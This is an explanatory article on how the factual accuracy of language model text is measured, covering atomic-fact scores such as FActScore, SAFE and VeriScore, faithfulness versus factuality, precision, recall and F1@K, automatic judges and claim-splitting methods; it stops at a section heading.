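# Measuring the factual accuracy of language model outputs: atomic facts, faithfulness scores and expert ground truth

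## What does it mean to measure whether a model's text is accurate?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked for a biography or a summary of a contract, it usually produces several fluent paragraphs that are mostly right but wrong in some places. Researchers call the wrong or unsupported parts hallucinations. Measuring factual accuracy means putting a number on how much of the text is correct and supported, so that people can compare models or decide how far to trust one.

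There are three main ways to measure whether a model's text is accurate. One splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a body of text such as Wikipedia. Another scores each sentence on whether a given document supports it, such as the article a model had to summarise. The third compares a model's answers with answers or required facts that experts prepared in advance.

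All of this machinery exists because the obvious approach, marking an answer true or false, breaks down quickly. Suppose someone asks a model who Marie Curie was and gets this (invented) answer:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. After her wedding she toured France by bicycle. She died in Paris in 1934.

The answer's only error is the place of death. Curie died at a sanatorium in Passy, in the French Alps. If the whole answer is graded as either true or false, it is false, and an answer describing Curie as a Viennese opera singer would get the same grade. Grading each sentence separately helps only a little, because the last sentence has the right year and the wrong place. The text can be split further into seven facts: place of birth, year of birth, two prizes with their dates, the bicycle tour,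 place of death and year of death. Six of the seven are true, which is a much fairer description of the answer.

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They also compared two sample answers, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10.0%. Both would score zero under a rule that requires every fact to be right. Some earlier measures had added a "partly supported" label, but Min and colleagues thought it was too subjective and likely to cause disagreement among annotators.

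### Factuality and faithfulness

Counting the true pieces requires something to check them against. Factuality is agreement with the world, which in practice means agreement with a trusted knowledge source. Faithfulness is agreement with the document the text was meant to be based on, whether or not that document is correct.

A text can be faithful to its source without being factually accurate, and vice versa. If a school handout on Curie misprints the year of her chemistry prize as 1921, a summary that repeats "1921" is faithful to the handout but factually wrong. A summary that adds that Curie was born in Warsaw is unfaithful if the handout doesn't say so, even though the addition is true. A model that corrected the date to 1911 without comment would also lose marks for faithfulness.

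The distinction comes from research on automatic summarisation around 2020, above all *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each of 500 BBC news articles. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words the article did not support. Even for the best system, 73.1% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked, which left 26.9% faithful. In a second round, the annotators could use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true anyway. Few were, and counting them raised the best system's share of faithful or true summaries only to 34.7%.

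So for those systems, unfaithful output was mostly wrong. But the annotators also marked the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce the same articles, and 76.9% of those contained something the article lacked. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were factual and did not check them. The journalists knew more than the articles contained. For example, one article about the race for London mayor never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's sentence correctly gives it as 2016.

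Whether such additions count as a fault depends on what the text is for. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers, but favoured allowing true background knowledge. Someone who wants a contract summarised would probably prefer no additions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that a faithfulness test partly measures instruction-following, since a model has to confine itself to the given text when told to. "Hallucination" is the usual word for both kinds of failure, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it counts.

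### Supported, contradicted, not mentioned

We can check the invented answer against a short encyclopedia entry on Curie that gives her birth, her two prizes and her death at Passy in 1934. The entry supports five of the answer's seven facts. It contradicts the death in Paris, because that claim and the entry can't both be true. It doesn't mention the bicycle tour, so it gives no grounds for judging that claim either way.

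These verdicts are based on entailment. A text entails a statement if someone reading the text would accept that the statement follows from it. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instruct their automatic judge (a language model that assigns the verdicts) to imagine a careful reader who had "only these claim sentences and nothing else" and ask whether that reader would be confident of the fact. Plausibility is not enough, and outside knowledge does not count. The direction of entailment also matters. "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" entails "Curie won a Nobel Prize", but the second sentence does not entail the first. A claim is supported if the source entails it, contradicted if the source entails its denial, and usually called "neutral" if the source entails neither. Researchers have trained models to sort claims into these three categories.

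Many measures merge the last two verdicts into one label, "not supported", which is weaker than "false" but easily confused with it. The Curies did go cycling after their wedding, but a short entry has no room for it. Sometimes the source does contain the fact and the checker misses it. Min and colleagues describe an annotator who marked as not supported a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia does contain this fact, but on the page about *Românul* rather than the page about Arbore. Fan and colleagues point out that a widely used automatic checker uses only the short snippets that a Google search returns. If the evidence is further down the page, in a table or a footnote, the checker can label a true claim unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also lead it to accept a false claim.

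Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions, separating claims the evidence contradicts from those it neither backs nor contradicts, which they call "not supported". "Not supported" was the largest group for every model on every set, well ahead of contradictions. Contradictions were most common in biographies, probably because a wrong birth year directly contradicts the right one. The six models were small or older, so the proportions may not carry over to the best current systems. Still, a low score in a study like this could mean that the model invents things or that the evidence is thin, and a reader can't tell which from the label "not supported" alone.

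The reverse caution applies to "supported". Against the misprinted handout, a chemistry prize in 1921 is fully supported.

### Precision, recall and abstention

The simplest way to turn verdicts into a score is factual precision, the share of the claims in a text that are supported:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

The Curie answer scores 5/7, or 71%, against the short entry. Six of its seven claims, or 86%, are true, and the claim about the bicycle tour accounts for the difference.

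Precision alone is easy to satisfy. A model that answers "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and stops there scores 100%. Factual recall covers the other side:

recall = required facts that the text contains ÷ all required facts

Suppose a good short answer should give five facts: Curie's birthplace, her two Nobel Prizes, and her discoveries of polonium and radium. The invented answer gives her birthplace and both prizes but neither discovery, so its recall is 3/5, or 60%. A common way to combine precision and recall is their harmonic mean, called F1, which is low if either is low. Here F1 is 65%.

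Recall is awkward to measure because someone has to decide which facts belong on the list. Jafari and colleagues automate this. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for how directly it answers the question and for how central it is to the topic. A missing central fact can then lower the score more than a missing trivial one. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out a simpler method that needs no list. It divides the number of supported facts by a target number K and caps the result at 1. This rewards quantity, regardless of which facts are included. With K set at five, the Curie answer gets full marks for recall even though it never mentions radium.

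*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes even the better versions of both scores for treating an answer as a flat list of separate facts. The scores don't account for order or grouping, so a set of instructions with two steps swapped could score perfectly if every step was correct.

An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. It makes no claims, so its precision would be zero divided by zero, and the designer of a measure has to decide how to handle it. Min and colleagues exclude abstentions from FActScore, their measure based on atomic facts. ChatGPT abstained on about 14% of their biography requests and scored 58% on the rest; counting every abstention as zero would have lowered its score to 50%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by abstaining often. But abstaining is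 sometimes the only right response, for instance when a question is about something that does not exist, and a measure that penalized every abstention would reward models for making up answers.

### The four choices behind every score

Any measure of accuracy requires four choices: what unit of text to check, what reference to check it against, who or what does the judging, and how to combine the judgments into one score. Two scores are comparable only if they share all four choices, and published scores often differ in at least one.

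Measuring accuracy means checking a unit of text, which can be an atomic fact, a sentence or a whole answer, against a reference. *UFO* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of reference: evidence written by people, reference documents, search engine results, and the knowledge stored in another language model. It uses the other model only when a search finds nothing, since that model may hallucinate too.

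Small differences in the reference can change a score a lot. Min and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues both checked biographies of a set of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% in the first study, in 2023, and GPT-4o mini, a later model from the same company, scored 13% in the second. The later model is unlikely to be that much less accurate. Much of the gap probably arose because the human annotators in the first study could consult all of English Wikipedia, whereas the automatic judge in the second had only the passages that a search step retrieved.

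People are the obvious choice to judge accuracy, but they are slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. Most large evaluations therefore use an automatic judge, which makes its own errors, as OpenAI acknowledges in a note beneath the results in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

The last choice, how to add up the results, can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a typical current set-up, in which a grading model with web access looks for errors and the company reports both the share of all claims that contain an error and the share of responses that contain at least one. The second rate is normally higher, because one wrong claim is enough for a response to count. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with earlier models, has a similar pair of figures. For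 the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had a major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 when measured by claims and about 4.6 when measured by responses.

It isn't always clear whether a published error rate counts claims or responses. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers had no errors when the model could search the web, so about 6% had at least one. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released the same day, puts the model's "hallucination rate" with browsing below 1% in five fields, including law and finance, but the sentence with that figure doesn't specify which it counts. Both numbers can be correct. Error rates also depend on the questions used. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI deliberately picked prompts that were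 likely to produce errors, and it warns that the resulting rates do not describe everyday use.

In their usual forms, the three families make the four choices like this:

| | Atomic-fact scores | Faithfulness scores | Expert ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Short statement with one piece of information | Sentence | Whole answer, or each required fact |
| Reference | Knowledge source such as Wikipedia or web search results | The document the text was meant to rest on | Answers, required facts or labels from experts |
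| Judge | Human annotators, or a model working from retrieved passages | Entailment model or general language model | Experts, or a model comparing the answer with theirs |
| Number | Share of facts supported (precision), sometimes with recall | Share of sentences supported, or an average score | Share of answers correct, or share of required facts present (recall) |
| Property measured | Factuality | Faithfulness | Mostly factuality |

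Some measures fall between the columns. HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, requires models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. The unit comes from the first column, but the reference is a document the model chose, which is closer to the second. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail either check. It was about 30% for the best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. One failure was a claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model cited the right paper but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

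## How does a score based on atomic facts work?

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for most later scores of this type. For a single answer y with N atomic facts, of which the knowledge source supports S, the score is simply factual precision,

f(y) = S ÷ N

and the model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it answers. Because the average runs over answers and not over facts, a short answer weighs as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one answer with 10 facts, all supported, and another with 40 facts, 20 of them supported. Its FActScore is 75%, the average of 100% and 50%, even though the source supports only 30 of its 50 facts, or 60%.

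Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact matters equally, and the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information. Each assumption sometimes fails. Historians can argue for years about whether a reform succeeded. A wrong profession misleads a reader more than a wrong date for a minor award, but the formula penalizes both equally. Wikipedia's article on Tim Fischer, an Australian politician, gave two different years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See.

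Min and colleagues chose biographies and English Wikipedia for their test because that combination comes fairly close to meeting the assumptions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people well and seldom contradicts itself.

### The 183 biographies

The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across four world regions and five levels of rarity, from names that hardly ever appear in text to names that appear very often. They asked three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI could search the web. InstructGPT then split every biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected its work, merging facts in 34% of cases and splitting them further in 18%. A separate group of annotators with fact-checking experience then looked for each fact in Wikipedia.

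InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These figures are for systems from 2022 and 2023, so they don't indicate how accurate chatbots are now.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also halved over the same range, even though it could look people up. Earlier research on questions with short answers had suggested that access to a search engine largely solves this problem, but it didn't for whole biographies. Precision also fell from the start of a biography to its end for all three systems. Min and colleagues think this is likely because biographies open with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake leads to later ones.

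PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% was surprisingly low, since a system that simply copied the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%. A review of 30 of its unsupported facts found that a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence over a word or a number. For example, one output named the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Almost a quarter were harder to reject, because the annotator had to read a whole page to confirm that it never mentioned a detail such as a film or a donation. Three of the 30 were the annotators' own mistakes. PerplexityAI's citations didn't indicate which sentences were accurate, since 36.0% of the supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

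### Facts that are beside the point

Annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", and the way a score treats it can matter a great deal. One biography in the study was of the singer Ylona Garcia. A sentence in it names three TV shows that she appeared in and gives the full title of one of them, *ASAP*. That sentence yields eight atomic facts:

| Atomic fact (reworded) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several TV shows | Supported |
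| One of those shows was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters mean "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a show on television | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a show on television | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a show on television | Irrelevant |

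The two irrelevant facts may well be true, but nobody reading about Garcia needs them if she was never in those shows. The annotators could set such facts aside without looking them up. The published totals imply that irrelevant facts still count in the denominator, so the Garcia sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, rather than 4/6, or 67%. Averaged over all 183 prompts, PerplexityAI's results were 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Its published score of 71.5% is 64.9 divided by the sum of those three percentages, 90.8.

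Excluding irrelevant facts would raise PerplexityAI's score from about 71% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%, widening PerplexityAI's lead from 13 points to 21. PerplexityAI would gain more because it often copied search results about the wrong person. Asked for a biography of John Estes, it described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. About a quarter of its biographies contained irrelevant sentences like these, compared with about 1% of ChatGPT's.

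There is a case for either rule. If someone asks about John Estes and gets accurate facts about William, the answer is bad, and a measure that ignored those facts would miss the failure. In the Garcia sentence, though, keeping the irrelevant facts penalizes the model twice for each mistake, once for putting her in the show and once for adding that the show is on television. It also gives the model extra credit for *ASAP*, where one correct claim is followed by two more supported facts.

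### Replacing the human checkers

Checking one biography by hand meant going through 26 to 41 facts, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts. For each fact, a search program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page, each at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A second language model, the judge, then receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?" The fact counts as supported if the judge answers "True" or gives "True" a higher probability than "False".

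The judge needs the passages to score accurately. When ChatGPT judged the facts from memory, it scored its own biographies at 90.1%, while human annotators scored them at 58.3%. Even with passages, a judge can accept a fact because it seems likely. For example, a judge based on Meta's LLaMA model accepted the unsupported fact that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of the name, although a Wikipedia passage describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. The researchers added a second test for this judge, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well the missing word can be predicted from Wikipedia passages. A fact had to pass both tests to count as supported.

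There are two ways to ask how good such a judge is. One is to compare its estimate of a system's overall score with the human score. The other is to look at single facts and measure how well the judge picks out the unsupported ones, using F1, the combination of precision and recall. The two comparisons favoured different judges:

| | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
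|---|---|---|---|
| Score from human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Estimate by ChatGPT as judge | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Estimate by LLaMA with the extra test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT's F1 on single facts | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA's F1 on single facts | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

ChatGPT was better at judging single facts in every column, but its overall scores were less accurate on the first two sets of biographies. Most of its errors were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support, which raised the score. LLaMA made more errors, but they were in both directions and largely cancelled out. Suppose 60 out of 100 facts are supported. A judge whose only mistakes are accepting eight unsupported facts reports 68%. A judge that makes 20 mistakes, ten in each direction, reports 60%. The second judge is better for estimating the total, even though the first is better for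 finding which sentences to correct.

However, the errors cancel only by chance, and whether they do depends on the text as well as the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported facts and wrongly accepts 15% of unsupported ones. If 60% of the facts are supported, each kind of error affects 6% of the total and the estimate is exact. If 90% are supported, the judge wrongly rejects 9% of the total and wrongly accepts only 1.5%, so the estimate is 82.5%. A similar imbalance may explain why LLaMA's estimate was almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems.

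Min and colleagues say their estimator has an error rate below 2%. That is correct for the better judge in each column, but someone testing a new system has no human score to show which judge is better. Min and colleagues recommend running both judges and reporting how closely the results agree.

They did this themselves for 12 language models and a set of human-written biographies, covering 500 new people. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion, but GPT-4 got 73.1% from one judge and 59.9% from the other. The top two models also swapped places, with GPT-4 slightly ahead of ChatGPT in one list and slightly behind it in the other. When scores range as widely as these, from 16% to 73%, they can be highly correlated and still disagree about the level of every good model and about which is best.

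The original estimator has also become difficult to use, because it depends on commercial models and on an early LLaMA version that is now hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it so that any model on the sharing platform Hugging Face can do the splitting or the judging. They tried four open models as judges on the original human-labelled data. Google's Gemma came closest overall. It gave the three systems 48.8%, 60.0% and 67.3%, which keeps them in the right order but narrows the spread from 29 points to less than 19. Olmo's scores were far too high, with InstructGPT at 67.1% instead of 42.5%. Olmo was good at splitting text, though, and its developers have published its training data, so Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo to split and Gemma to judge.

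With that pairing, ten of the models from the 2023 study kept nearly the same ranking, and the correlation with the original scores was again above 0.99, but every score was lower. GPT-4 got 50.1%, so the same set of biographies has three published FActScores that span 23 points. A FActScore therefore needs to be reported with the name of its judge, and comparisons are safest between scores in the same table.

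### From biographies to the open web

FActScore checks facts about a person against that person's Wikipedia page, but an answer to a question such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" has no single corresponding page. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) was the best-known early attempt to deal with this problem. Wei and colleagues released it in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions written by GPT-4 on 38 topics. Some of the questions are about specific objects, such as a person or place, and others are about broader concepts.

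SAFE splits an answer into claims using a prompt from FActScore. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, a step known as decontextualisation. This matters more when searching the web than when checking a known page, because a search for "His notable film credits include *The Game*" is of little use without knowing who "he" is. A language model then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. If it is, SAFE searches Google for evidence, and the model decides whether the results support the claim. *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, lists GPT-3.5 as the model used for these steps.

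The search engine can be replaced. *FactAlign* (2024), a project on training models to be more accurate, used a search over Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which matter most for finding errors.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found several faults in SAFE. Its rewriting and relevance steps are slow and expensive. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. The relevance step also discarded claims that were worth checking. Their main complaint was that both SAFE and FActScore try to turn everything in a text into a claim. That works for biographies, which contain little besides claims. In other kinds of writing it produces "claims" such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" or "3.2 is a number", and a model can lose points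 for a personal anecdote or a figure of speech that no search could confirm.

VeriScore, their alternative, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. A language model extracts the claims one sentence at a time. It is also given up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace "he" with a name without a separate rewriting step. As one would hope, the method found far fewer verifiable claims in creative stories (0.03 per sentence) than in biographies (2.08 per sentence).

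Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The setup somewhat favoured VeriScore. The researchers told the annotators to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimise, and left out SAFE's relevance step to save money. That step might have removed some of the unverifiable claims. Still, the annotators also preferred VeriScore's lists for biographies, the kind of text for which the older splitting prompt was designed.

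To check a claim, VeriScore uses it as a Google query and gives the judge up to ten results, each with its title and a short snippet. The claim counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim with three parts, so if the year were wrong, the whole claim would count as unsupported. A method that split it into three atomic facts would still count two of them as supported. A VeriScore precision of 70% therefore represents a different amount of error from a FActScore of 70%.

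When people checked 320 of these claims against the search results, 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted, and the results were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported", and they acknowledge that this label can obscure the difference. For example, a model had written that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The claim was labelled unsupported because no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, but even after a long search the researchers found no evidence for or against it. Claims in explanatory answers are also longer than those in biographies, averaging 12 words against 7, and a longer claim has more parts that a snippet may not cover.

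Scoring 400 answers with OpenAI's models cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained two small open models to extract and judge the claims. Extraction alone still took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster measure based on VeriScore.

### Adding recall: F1@K

All the scores described so far are forms of precision, so they don't measure how many facts a text contains. In the 2023 study, the smallest versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a FActScore of about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts each and Vicuna's about 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore had more than twice as many supported facts as Alpaca's, and more than twice as many unsupported ones.

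SAFE and VeriScore both deal with length by means of a target number of facts, K, as *FactCorrector* does. With S supported claims out of N, the formulas are

P = S ÷ N

R = S ÷ K, capped at 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

P is factual precision, and R stands in for factual recall. A model's final score is the average of F1@K over its answers.

Which of two answers to the same question scores higher can depend on K. For example, a short answer might make 10 claims, all supported, while a long one makes 50, of which 35 are supported.

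| | Short answer (10 of 10 supported) | Long answer (35 of 50 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 100% | 82% |
| K = 32 | 48% | 82% |
| K = 64 | 27% | 61% |

The short answer scores higher when K is 14 or less, but from 15 upwards the long answer does, despite its 15 unsupported claims.

A little algebra shows how strong the pull towards length is. When an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

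F1@K = 2S ÷ (N + K)

Adding one more claim raises N by 1, and raises S by 1 only if the claim is supported. The expected score goes up whenever the chance of support is greater than S ÷ (N + K), which is half the current score. At K = 32 the short answer scores 48%, so adding any claim with at least a one-in-four chance of being right would raise its expected score. Since the score can't exceed 100%, adding a claim that is more likely right than wrong always raises the expected score until S reaches K. Beyond that point only precision counts, and the incentive to guess disappears.

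Song and colleagues found that an older version of GPT-3.5, which wrote about 16 sentences per answer, averaged 56.0 on their tests, while a newer version, which wrote about nine, averaged 43.5. They attribute the newer version's low score to its short answers, which hurt its recall, but they say it is debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred. After all, the later facts in a long answer are the most likely to be wrong.

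Researchers have no agreed way to choose K. K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, calculated separately for each type of question. This gave them a K of 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday ChatGPT requests. With this method, a model's score also depends on which other models are tested. If a few models that give long answers are added, K rises, and a concise model's score falls even though its answers are the same. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower K. *FactAlign* uses a K of 100 and prompts the models to include as many details and examples as possible.

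*HalluLens* gives LongFact results at two values of K. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, presumably because its answers were shorter. Quoting one of these scores without its K could make the same model look nearly perfect or mediocre.

### How recent models score

By 2025 the best models made few errors on these prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that August, describes tests on LongFact questions and on requests for biographies in the style of FActScore. OpenAI's o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer. Further copies of o3 then checked them in batches of ten, using a web browser, and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI's charts give error rates per claim, both with browsing and without it for the models under test:

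| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, with browsing | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3, with browsing | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3, no browsing | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o, no browsing | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

GPT-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. With browsing, about 1% of its claims were wrong, less than a fifth of o3's rate. The gap with o3 was largest on biographies without browsing, where a model has to rely on memory for facts about particular people.

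This 1% isn't directly comparable to the 42% of ChatGPT's facts that failed in 2023. Models have certainly improved, but the test changed too. The judge could search the whole web, so a true claim no longer failed because it was missing from Wikipedia. The new test also excluded irrelevant claims, whereas the original study included them in the total and counted them against the model. OpenAI reported only the error rate, without F1@K, so these figures don't measure how complete an answer is.

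LongFact has also become an easy test. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, got only 1.1% of its claims about objects wrong without web access, a lower error rate than gpt-5-thinking had under the same conditions. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which reprints part of an article from *Nature*, highlights this result. Yet on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found errors in 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims, even with browsing. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking on those prompts was 4.5%, also several times its rate on LongFact. LongFact's questions, which GPT-4 wrote about well-documented subjects, are evidently much easier for models than the questions people ask.

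When error rates are this low, the results also depend more on the judge's accuracy. If a judge flags 1% of all claims as wrong, its mistaken flags can't exceed 1% of all claims, but the figure doesn't show how many false claims the judge missed. If it missed half of them, the true error rate would be about 2% rather than the reported 1%. The judge here, o3, was also one of the models being compared.

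LongFact still appears in laboratories' reports. In June 2026 the tracking site LLM Stats listed a score of 0.980 for Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, the only model on the site's LongFact page. If that score is precision, about 2% of the model's claims lacked support. If it is F1@K, it also depends on the length of the answers and the choice of K.

OpenAI has turned to other tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, measures hallucination with SimpleQA's short questions. The hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, mentions neither LongFact nor FActScore. Instead, OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Conversations chosen this way leave far more room to see a difference between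 two strong models than a test on which both get 99% of their claims right.

Researchers who train models to write more accurate long answers still regularly use scores based on atomic facts. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 in place of the small open models that Song and colleagues trained for it.

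## What goes wrong when a text is split into atomic facts?

Every score in the previous section depends on how the text is split into facts, so the same answer can get different scores. The invented answer about Marie Curie scored 5/7, or 71%, against the short encyclopedia entry. Another splitter might keep each place together with its year, as in "Curie died in Paris in 1934". That gives five facts, three of them supported, and a score of 60%. A third might separate each Nobel Prize from its date, which gives nine facts, seven of them supported, and a score of 78%.

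There is no standard way to split a text into atomic facts. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT answers with human fact-checking labels, compares ChatGPT's splits with those of human annotators. ChatGPT and the annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66.

### The score moves with the splitting method

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the splitting method affects FActScore. They took biographies of 500 people, which Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, and split each biography in six ways. The texts, the Wikipedia passages and the judge stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the splitting.

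Five of the six methods prompt a language model. One uses FActScore's own prompt, and another uses the same examples with a reworded instruction. A third uses a prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, and a fourth also gives the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fifth is Wanner and colleagues' own and draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. In their method, each fact should state one property of one thing or one relation between two things, and they split 21 sentences this way by hand as examples for the model. The sixth method, PredPatt, is a program that extracts claims from a sentence's grammar, and a language model then turns them into readable sentences.

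Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare the splitters themselves. The judge receives the original sentence in place of Wikipedia and decides whether that sentence supports each fact. DecompScore is the average number of supported facts per biography. PredPatt, for example, produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, which does not support that claim.

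| Splitting method | Facts per biography | DecompScore | FActScore, average of 12 models | FActScore, GPT-4 | FActScore, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| FActScore's examples, reworded instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 56.1% | 52.1% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
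| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |

Splitting the text with PredPatt instead of FActScore's own prompt lowered the average FActScore by 11 points and ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4. About 14% of PredPatt's facts did not follow from the sentences they came from, so the models being evaluated lost points for the splitter's mistakes.

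The prompted methods agree much better. Their averages lie within 2.3 points of each other, even though the finest split has more than twice as many facts as the coarsest. GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT under all five methods, but its score varies by five points, and the ranking of models with similar scores can change. The smallest Vicuna scores slightly higher than the smallest Alpaca with WiCE's prompt and lower with the other four. So a sensible splitter mostly preserves large differences between models, but small differences depend on the choice of splitter.

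Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any fact that the original sentence doesn't support before looking up the rest. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%, and ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. Most of ChatGPT's gain probably comes from removing refusals rather than from better splitting. A splitter turns a refusal, such as an apology for having no information about a person, into "facts" that Wikipedia can't support. Min and colleagues had left refusals out, and their score for ChatGPT on the same biographies was 60.4%, almost the same as the filtered figure. For InstructGPT, the filter added only 0.4 points. It also didn't bring the prompted methods' average scores closer together, which still differed by 2.4 points.

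DecompScore only counts facts, so a splitter that wrote every fact twice would double its score. Wanner and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no target value to show when a split is fine enough. None of the methods they tried divided Alfred Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year, and it isn't obvious that any should.

### Small facts lose their context

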